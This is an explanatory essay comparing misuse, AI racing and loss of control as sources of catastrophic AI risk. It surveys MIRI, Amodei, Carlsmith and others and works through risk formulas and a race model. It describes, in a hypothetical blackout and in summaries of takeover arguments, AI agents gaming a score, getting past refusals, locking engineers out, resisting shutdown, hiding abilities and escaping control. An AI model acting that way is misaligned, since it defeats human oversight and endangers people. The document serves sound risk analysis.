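# Misuse, racing and loss of control: where researchers locate the main danger from advanced AI

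## What separates misuse, loss of control and competitive pressure

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the more capable systems that companies expect to build next. Many researchers think these systems could do as much harm as a war or a pandemic, but they disagree about where the harm would come from. Some worry mostly about the people who will get hold of the technology, including terrorists, governments and AI companies' own executives. Others expect the systems to escape everyone's control, even that of well-meaning developers. Still others blame competition, which pushes companies and countries to move faster than they themselves think wise. Some doubt that the danger is nearly that large.

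An invented case makes these worries easier to tell apart. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts on computers by itself, breaks into the control software of several countries' electricity grids and shuts them down. The power stays off for two weeks. Hospitals run out of generator fuel, water pumps stop, and thousands of people die. Investigators agree on every technical detail of the intrusion, but they could still reach very different conclusions about why it happened.

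### One blackout, several explanations

Perhaps a ransom gang ordered the attack. It opened an account with the company that built the agent, found a wording that got past the agent's refusals, directed it to attack the grid and demanded money. This is *misuse*, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or seize power. Such a *malicious actor* can be a lone criminal, a state or an insider at the AI company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses a narrower definition that covers only what a user does against the developer's wishes. That definition would exclude a chief executive who turned the company's own system on the grid. The wider definition is better for comparing dangers, because people who fear misuse are often thinking of a few powerful people with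 a very powerful AI system.

Or perhaps nobody told the agent to take over the grid's computers. The company had trained it to find weak points in the company's own network and had scored it on the number of machines it took over. The agent continued beyond that network and took over grid computers because they added to its score. When engineers tried to remove it, it locked them out of the control rooms. *Alignment* means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. This agent was *misaligned* because it pursued a different goal.

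The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes more than one way that misalignment can arise. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want, as the company did here by counting machines. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from sound training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

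The 2026 report uses *loss of control* only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment alone does not meet this definition. If the engineers get the agent off the grid by morning, the company has a faulty product but has not lost control in this sense.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In *active* loss of control, the system works against oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over decisions until little meaningful oversight remains, either because the decisions are too fast and opaque to check or because people have come to trust the system. Passive loss of control could also cause a blackout. Grid operators might let AI systems balance supply for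 ten years, lose the staff who knew how to do it by hand, and then be unable to follow or reverse a series of the systems' decisions. Active loss of control can even be deliberate, since a person could instruct a system to resist all interference and ignore any later order, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

The investigators might also find that the company's managers dropped the last month of safety tests to launch before a rival that had announced its date. This is *racing*, which means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if rivals were not doing the same. Skipping the tests out of laziness would not count. Racing is only part of the explanation, because somebody or something still had to attack the grid. The missing tests might have caught either the wording the gang used or the agent's tendency to leave the network.

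All of this could happen with an AI that is very good at breaking into computers but doesn't outperform people in general. The gravest scenarios assume broader abilities. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Engineers facing a superintelligent agent would probably never regain control of the grid, and a gang that commanded one would have little reason to demand a ransom. Researchers use these terms loosely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply "AGI" to systems that surpass humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, and note that others would call these superintelligent.

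### From two kinds of risk to four

Writers on AI risk used to divide it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this division missed a great deal. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, so remedies such as guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits address that step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add *structural risk*, which is danger that comes from incentives and circumstances and would remain much the same if any one person behaved better. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

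Competitive pressure can indirectly cause what looks like a plain accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is from early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede, but so would weaker pressure.

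AI can also cause structural harm by changing the situation in which people compete. For example, AI might help one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its ability to strike back, would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed account, the railways' interlocking schedules forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

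*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, identifies four sources of risk and labels each with a type of cause. It treats competition as a separate source and splits the older category of "accident" into two.

| Source of risk | What Hendrycks and colleagues mean by it | Type of cause | In the blackout |
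|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI on purpose to cause large-scale harm | Intentional | The gang orders the attack |
| AI race | Competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them | Environmental or structural | Managers drop tests to beat a rival |
| Organisational risks | Complex systems and weak safety culture lead to accidents | Accidental | An employee leaves the model where thieves can copy it |
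| Rogue AIs | People cannot control systems more intelligent than they are | Internal | The agent leaves its test network and resists removal |

### Racing as a cause behind the others

The four sources differ in kind, so they can't simply be ranked by size as if they were alternatives. Malicious use and rogue AIs are ways in which harm happens. A race makes either of them more likely, and a badly run organisation often does too.

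Hendrycks and colleagues call all four of their risk categories "proximate causes" in their conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. In one, a corporate race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it. In another, an intense race and poor organisational safety lead a research team to mistake gains in general capability for safety work. This leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, and the company releases a powerful one that it cannot control. In both examples, the race is an early cause of the harm rather than the proximate one.

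The *International AI Safety Report* similarly says that if avoiding loss of control takes a lot of work, intense competition makes companies less likely to do enough of it, a trade-off that researchers have also modelled formally. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that if structure is a way of looking at risks, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, because one can look at any risk that way. One can instead ask how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how far better incentives would reduce it.

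In most accounts of an AI catastrophe, racing causes harm through misuse or loss of control, but there are exceptions. In the nuclear case, rivalry between states leads to catastrophe without a misuser or an out-of-control system. Competition also accounts almost entirely for passive loss of control, in which competent people with no ill will hand a little more control to AI systems each year because their rivals do.

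The question "malicious actors or racing?" is about which cause matters most, not which of two rival disasters will happen. The natural way to answer it is to remove one cause and see how much danger is left. Suppose the AI companies signed a binding agreement and took all the time they wanted. If gangs and governments would still turn the finished systems into weapons, misuse is the bigger worry. Now suppose there were no attackers. If a company would still release an agent it could not control because a rival was a month behind, competition is the bigger worry. If careful companies with no rivals would still lose control because nobody knows how to align such a system, the underlying problem is technical. A person can also consistently hold that racing matters most and that the deaths will come through misuse.

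Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk makes the test more exact. It covers harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's conduct, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented them. In the case of the cancelled tests, if the rival would have released an equally untested agent a month later, one company's restraint would have delayed the danger by only a month, and the risk is structural. If the rival was testing properly all along, one reckless firm is to blame for the blackout, and ordinary liability law might deal with it.

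### Objections to the categories

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) attacked the older terms "accident" and "misuse". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) He thinks "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain who got precisely what he wanted. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He therefore considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change.

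The managers who dropped the tests fit his description well. "Misuse" is wrong because they did not want a blackout, and "accident" understates their fault because they knew what the tests were for. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrowed a finer scale from law, which has five levels: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. The gang acted with intent, while the managers were reckless, a category missing from the division into misuse and accident.

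Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, replied under Krueger's post that "accident" often does carry blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded more as though nobody in particular had done wrong. He seems to be right, and the same worry applies to talk of racing, since "our rivals left us no choice" is a better excuse than "it was an accident". Krueger granted the point but replied that "accident" leads people to think developers need only take more care, when incentives push them to take less. His main complaint was about treating "accident" and "misuse" as if they covered everything, and a list that also names competition addresses most of that complaint.

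Other cases fit several of these headings at once. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, whose firm will thrive if he buys an AI system that plans business strategy and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The systems eventually pour all the resources in the universe into a host of thriving 21st-century businesses. Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds like misuse. The outcome reflects the systems' values rather than his, which is misalignment. The legislators who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace regards this as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. It is also passive loss of control, since it happens through a series of individually sensible purchases.

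In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems are agents, he argued, misusing one means telling it to do something by itself, and everything after that instruction looks much the same as if the agent had started on its own. The technical work overlaps too. Developers need much the same tools to monitor users as to monitor AI systems, and finding a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model resembles finding a model that behaves well only until a certain moment.

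For policy, Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more. Publishing powerful models looks reckless if terrorists are building bioweapons, but it might help if states are, because states will have the AI anyway and defenders could use it. He would instead talk about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, and mostly leave aside who in the group is in charge.

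Ngo's view holds up while the blackout lasts, because the grid's defenders see the same intrusion and cut the same connections whether or not a gang is behind it. The defences that Shah and colleagues propose also support his view, since they use monitoring and access control against both misuse and misalignment. The difference shows afterwards, when police can arrest a gang's members and the company can vet its customers. If no person gave the order, there is nobody to arrest, and every other copy of the agent may have the same goal, including the copies that honest customers are running in hospitals. The idea of a coalition also fits the cancelled tests badly, because the managers wanted to ship first, not to grab power illegitimately.

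Another reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment is that reducing one danger can increase the other, a conflict that is harder to see when the two are treated as one category. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that people can carry out a plan with an AI system only if it reliably does what they want. An agent that ignored its instructions would be useless to a criminal gang. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although techniques that do not are possible in principle. The risk depends largely on whose goals the system follows, since an agent that obeys any user will help criminals, while one that obeys a developer who forbids attacks serves only that developer.

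Shah and colleagues group AI risks under misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but they say this is not a categorisation, because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious actor to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the company. Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against bad people differ from defences against bad systems. In mixed cases, they would mostly combine both kinds of defence. They set structural risks aside, mainly because these often call for new norms or institutions that a developer can hardly supply. That limit on what one company can do is not evidence that structural risks are smaller.

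Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to one category. These include whether anyone intended it, whether a human or an AI acted, and whether one agent or many were involved. This captures Bob's case better than any single label could, but it is harder to use for deciding what to do first.

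The division into misuse, loss of control and competitive pressure is still useful for choosing safeguards. The company can vet customers and guard its model against the gang, and grid operators can repair their software. Developers need better alignment to keep the agent from straying, and monitoring that does not rely on its good behaviour. Governments need a rule that stops both the company and its rival from cancelling tests, or other precautions will be dropped next. But such a rule mainly gives developers more time. Whether another month of testing would have revealed what the agent was pursuing depends on how hard such systems are to control, even without time pressure.

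## The view that loss of control is the main danger, whoever builds the system

Some researchers think that no developer, however careful and unhurried, knows how to control an AI system much more intelligent than people. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a democracy, an army or a criminal gang builds one first. The best-known defenders of this view work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. In MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the institute's position, they write: "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

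Their argument concerns misaligned systems that seek power, and it doesn't require anyone to mean harm. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human abilities by a wide margin.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and without a shutdown, so a capable system with the wrong goal will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.
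4. Once a system is far more capable than people, they can no longer correct it.

If all four claims are true, the first superintelligence will probably take control of the world from people, who will survive only if its goals happen to allow it.

### How the argument works

The case for systems far beyond human ability rests mostly on hardware and precedent. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and a company can build a larger artificial brain by connecting more chips. MIRI notes that programs playing Go went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI also expects *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. As a lower bound on the result, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around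 the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that sceptics doubt such speed, since even the best ideas have to pass through procurement and production. But some of the people building AI accept most of this premise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps within a few years. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that such a country would have a fairly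 good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. He disagrees with MIRI about how likely it is to try.

That depends on the goals it acquires in training, when an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. Developers do not write those goals in by hand. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, and the agent that kept running to the coin's old position had learned one of the wrong ones. MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes, yet it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led to good nutrition until people invented junk food.

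In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use an artificial sweetener to make the same comparison. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they think training could leave a system with a preference as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The difference might show only once the system had more power over its surroundings than it had in training. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI may do mostly what people want during training but not at all once it is smarter.

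MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing the right goal for a system, from *inner alignment*, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, because developers are nowhere near being able to give a system a goal they have chosen. It also does not expect testing to reveal a failure, because a system that would seize power if it could has every reason to behave well until it can.

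The comparison with evolution shows that a precise training target can produce creatures with other goals, but not how often this happens or how much those goals differ from the target. Nobody supervised natural selection, whereas developers can examine a system, change its training and try again, at least while it is too weak to stop them. MIRI acknowledges that modern training is much less random than evolution.

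A system with a wrong goal would be fairly harmless if it did little to pursue it, but MIRI expects systems to be persistent because long tasks in an unpredictable world require it. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces and limits its opponent's options because these things help it win, not out of hostility. Similarly, a system whose goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them if it keeps running and if it has a thousand data centres instead of one, and very few if someone retrains it to write advertisements. Writers on AI risk call this pattern *instrumental convergence*, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

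People could die simply because they are in a superintelligence's way. They need land, energy, food and air that it could use for something else, and they might build a rival superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the manager of a hydroelectric project, who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build it.

One hope comes from economics. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker, so a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking over than by trading. People kept horses for work until cars replaced them, and after that the horses' survival depended on how fond people were of them. Another hope is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right.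 Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that a system could recognise such views without acting on them.

The argument from instrumental convergence also has a gap. It shows what would help a system reach its goal, but not that the system would go to any length to reach it. A theorem-prover might also have learned to stop when asked, or to stay within a budget. MIRI therefore has to argue that training cannot reliably instil such limits either, so its case depends more on the claim about training than talk of power-seeking suggests.

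Finally, Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could stop people who noticed the problem from switching it off, by copying itself across the internet, breaking into critical systems, or persuading them to leave it on. MIRI expects it to hide its abilities until it can win outright. Developers would therefore have to succeed on their first attempt, with a system unlike any they had tested. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with space travel, where engineers can try again after a failed landing, although the failure costs hundreds of millions of dollars and delays them by a few years.

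The faster AI improves, the less practice developers get before that attempt. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that MIRI's overall view depends on very fast progress, and that three years of work with near-human systems would make the likelihood of a takeover much harder to judge. In those years developers could study systems much like the dangerous ones and use them to help with safety research. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for alignment research. It also thinks developers can learn little about a system that might take over by studying one that has no chance of doing so. Both replies are reasonable, but three years of practice could still be useful.

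### How confident its defenders are

People who accept the outline of this argument give very different probabilities. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Soares write with similar confidence in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. Their claim covers any group, anywhere, that builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques.

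The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a much lower figure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, probably the most careful statement of the argument. He broke the argument into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities. In 2021 this gave him about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

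These figures aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, while MIRI's assumes that governments do little to stop them. This explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of four premises must be about 97% sure of each to reach 90%. MIRI defends its confidence by saying that many different paths lead to the same result. It finds no comfort in not knowing which goals a superintelligence will have, because most possible goals would be very bad for people, much as most lottery tickets lose.

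In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, takes the disagreement among experts as a sign of great uncertainty, and thinks that with stakes this high, uncertainty is reason enough to study the danger much more. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, suggesting 10% over twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments, and saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Rendall and colleagues endorse no figure. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who saw little basis for great certainty either that the danger is large or that there is none.

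In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides people worried about advanced AI into two camps, and warns that he is caricaturing both. Members of the larger camp put the chance of extinction between 5% and 50%. They think a ruthless superintelligence is possible, perhaps through carelessness or a race, but they do not expect one by default. Byrnes belongs to the smaller camp, which expects one unless someone makes a technical breakthrough and considers a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic.

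### Why the builder's intentions drop out

The case for ranking loss of control above misuse depends on both a high chance of losing control and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point that misuse requires a system that does as it is told. Suppose the ransom gang from the blackout trains a superintelligence and orders it to extort money from governments. If the gang can't control the system, the order makes no difference. The system pursues whatever goal its training happened to produce, and the gang dies along with its victims. The outcome would be the same if a health ministry had built the system to cure cancer.

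Bengio uses "rogue AIs" to mean systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not any person intended the outcome. MIRI thinks superintelligence would be more like a bomb that kills its maker and everyone else at an unpredictable time than like an ordinary powerful technology, which its builder can use against others. MIRI therefore sees nothing to gain from making sure that the right people build superintelligence before the wrong people do.

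The reasoning is valid only if *nobody* can control the system. If control is merely difficult, who builds the system matters a good deal, because a patient developer with a strong safety team might succeed where a reckless one would fail. Good intentions alone would still achieve little, but skill, time and a willingness to stop would help. MIRI says "whoever builds it" because it thinks controlling such a system is so far beyond present methods that the differences between developers hardly matter. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, partly because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

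MIRI's reasoning establishes that misuse requires control, but it does not address what people would do with a system they can control, or how bad the results would be. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He therefore worries that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

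A defender of the ranking could reply that people would still be the lesser danger, because human wrongdoers usually want to survive and others can oppose them. An extortionist needs victims who can pay, and a dictator needs subjects. Both have rivals and nervous subordinates. Once a misaligned superintelligence could run its own power plants and factories, it would not need people, and no person could match it.

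Most of history fits this claim. Amodei's explanation is that people able to kill on a huge scale may even be less likely than others to want to. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Threats and punishment do little to stop people who are willing to die or who want as many deaths as possible. Amodei thinks contagious weapons were beyond even these attackers, and he fears that AI will give people with the motive the skill they lack.

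AI could also weaken the opposition that wrongdoers face. In his reply to Amodei, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes much of the balance of power among humans to human limits. A person can be in only one place at a time, must rely on others, ages and dies. He was explaining why rival AI systems might not keep one another in check, but a dictator whose police and soldiers were obedient AI systems would also escape some of these limits, because no officer could refuse an order.

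The claim about wrongdoers holds up fairly well for people who want money or power, since they would usually leave survivors, though perhaps under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. It fails for people who want everyone dead. Whether loss of control is still the main danger depends on how likely such a person is to succeed, compared with the chance that nobody controls the system.

### A worked example

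The comparison is easier to follow with numbers. Let *a* be the chance of losing control of an advanced system, and let *m* be the chance of catastrophic misuse if control holds. Then

total risk = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*

The formula includes the factor (1 − *a*) because a system can be misused only if somebody controls it. The figures below illustrate how the formula works and are not estimates.

If *a* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.1, the total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, or 37%. Halving *a* through better alignment lowers the total to 23.5%, a drop of 13.5 percentage points. Ending misuse altogether lowers it by only 7 points. If control is much easier and *a* is 0.02, halving *a* lowers the total by 0.9 points, while ending misuse lowers it by 9.8. The table adds two more values of *a*, with *m* still at 0.1.

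| Chance of losing control (*a*) | Total risk | Saved by halving *a* | Saved by ending misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 40.5 points | 1 point |
| 0.3 | 37% | 13.5 points | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 19% | 4.5 points | 9 points |
| 0.02 | 11.8% | 0.9 points | 9.8 points |

The ranking therefore depends on *a*. When *m* is 0.1, ending misuse reduces the total risk more than halving *a* does if *a* is below about 0.18. This comparison is biased in favor of tackling misuse, since ending a risk altogether is harder than halving it. If either risk could only be halved, the two reductions would be equal when *a* and *m* were equal.

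This fits what Byrnes says about the two camps. He thinks people in the less pessimistic camp are probably at least as worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism and dictatorship as about loss of control. A lower *a* is enough to move misuse up their list of concerns, even if they consider it no more likely than MIRI does.

Halving *a* from 0.3 also lowers the overall risk by slightly less than 15 points, because somebody misuses the system in some of the cases where control now holds. This is the mildest form of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry that alignment can contribute to misuse, since the formula holds *m* fixed as alignment improves. If making systems more obedient also raised *m*, the reduction would be smaller still.

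The formula leaves out misuse of weaker, earlier systems. A model built several years before superintelligence might give a terrorist enough help to make a pathogen. Such an attack would come before anyone had an advanced system to lose control of, so it could happen even if *a* is high. Someone who puts *a* at 0.9 still has good reason to guard current models, and could consistently treat that as more urgent while believing that loss of control is the larger danger.

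The formula also counts all catastrophes equally, so an attack that kills ten million people counts as much as a takeover that kills everyone. Anyone who cares mainly about extinction should give loss of control extra weight, unless they think misuse is just as likely to kill everyone.

### Amodei's objection and the replies to it

Much depends on *a*, and Amodei thinks the four premises can't support a figure as high as MIRI's. As he describes the argument, a model learns in training to carry out many different tasks, and because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, it learns to seek power in general and then does so in the real world. He objects to treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. In his experience, tidy stories about AI often turn out wrong, especially stories about how a model will generalise from its training, and people who don't build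 these systems every day underestimate how often this happens.

His main example is the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text, and that later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

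Amodei still takes loss of control seriously. In his more moderate version, training produces many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of it will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, conclude that it is in a video game which it wins by defeating everyone else, or have a power-hungry personality. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable.

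He also does not expect good AI systems to keep bad ones in check. Companies use similar training methods, so the same flaw could appear in many systems at once. A few misaligned copies could also do great damage wherever attack is easier than defence.

Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, that the number of goals makes no difference. Because a single goal is simpler to explain, writers on AI risk used the example of a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips. A system that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would have the same reasons to take over. This reply addresses the word "narrow" in Amodei's description, but not his doubt that models pursue goals consistently at all.

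Mowshowitz argues that power is useful to nearly any agent, including one that follows rules or tries to be virtuous. He expects current models to lose their psychological complexity as they improve, because he sees it as a way of coping with their limitations. He also thinks Amodei is wrong to picture a country of geniuses that stays much the same for years, since its first project would be to build something smarter. If he is right, findings about the personalities of today's models might be a poor guide to their successors.

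Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, argues that a company whose project might destroy the world should have to show that it won't, and that Amodei instead asks critics to prove that it will. In Liron Shapira's recorded conversation *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Stewart also disputes the "inevitability" that Amodei attributes to his opponents. This objection is fair, because MIRI says governments can still prevent the catastrophe. But "upward of 90%" is close to "inevitable", and Amodei's complaint about overconfidence applies to both.

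Byrnes, who was not replying to Amodei, gives the fullest account of why superintelligence could be ruthless when today's models mostly are not. He argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in two ways. The first is to imitate skilled people, which he thinks accounts for nearly all the abilities of current language models. Most people are not ruthless, so AIs that imitate them aren't either. The second is to search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Such programs exploit every loophole unless someone prevents it. For example, a program given the goal of making a person happy might drug them. Byrnes thinks only the second method can take an AI far beyond what people already know. Either language models will never become superintelligent and some other design will, or developers will find a way to make language models do this kind of search at full strength. He expects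 a ruthless system in both cases.

One commenter answered that a model that begins by imitating people might keep humanlike goals even as it learns to search for results. People, for example, invented science and industry by pursuing goals over long periods, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees that social instincts keep most people from being ruthless, but thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI anything equivalent.

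Amodei is right that none of this amounts to proof. But MIRI argues that advanced systems will pursue goals persistently because long and difficult tasks require it, so his phrase "hidden assumptions" is misleading. He also says little about systems far more capable than his country of geniuses. The commenter's exchange with Byrnes goes further because it concerns something developers can observe. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding results, and if Byrnes is right, those models should become more ruthless as this training replaces imitation. If they don't, Amodei's looser picture becomes more plausible.

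On that looser view, *a* is neither negligible nor close to one, and it depends heavily on how much care developers take. Amodei expects the commercial race between AI companies to make it increasingly hard to take that care.

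## The view that competition is what makes loss of control likely

Many people who fear losing control of AI think a developer that took its time would have a fair chance of staying in control, but they expect competition to make developers rush. Every company could prefer a safe system to a dangerous one and still do too little safety work, because a company that stops to do more may lose its lead to one that does less.

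### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

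In the model, every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster, and a team with no rivals would take complete precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The easiest case to work out has two teams that know each other's capability. Call the difference between them the lead, Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the stronger team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The weaker team will therefore overtake if

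*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can afford precautions up to Δ/*e* and no more. Its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. The results for a lead of 0.2 are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At enmity 0.5, both teams would do better if the leader took complete precautions and the weaker team let it win. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the weaker team 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader is that careful, the weaker team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader knows this and cuts its precautions, the weaker team cuts its own in response, and they continue until the weaker team would no longer gain by overtaking.

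### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster because it shrinks the leader's advantage over second place. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At enmity 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 2/3 to 5/6. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as finding that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

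The effect of information is more surprising. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. If capability runs from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more relative to precautions, their formulas give these average chances of disaster at enmity 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
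| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

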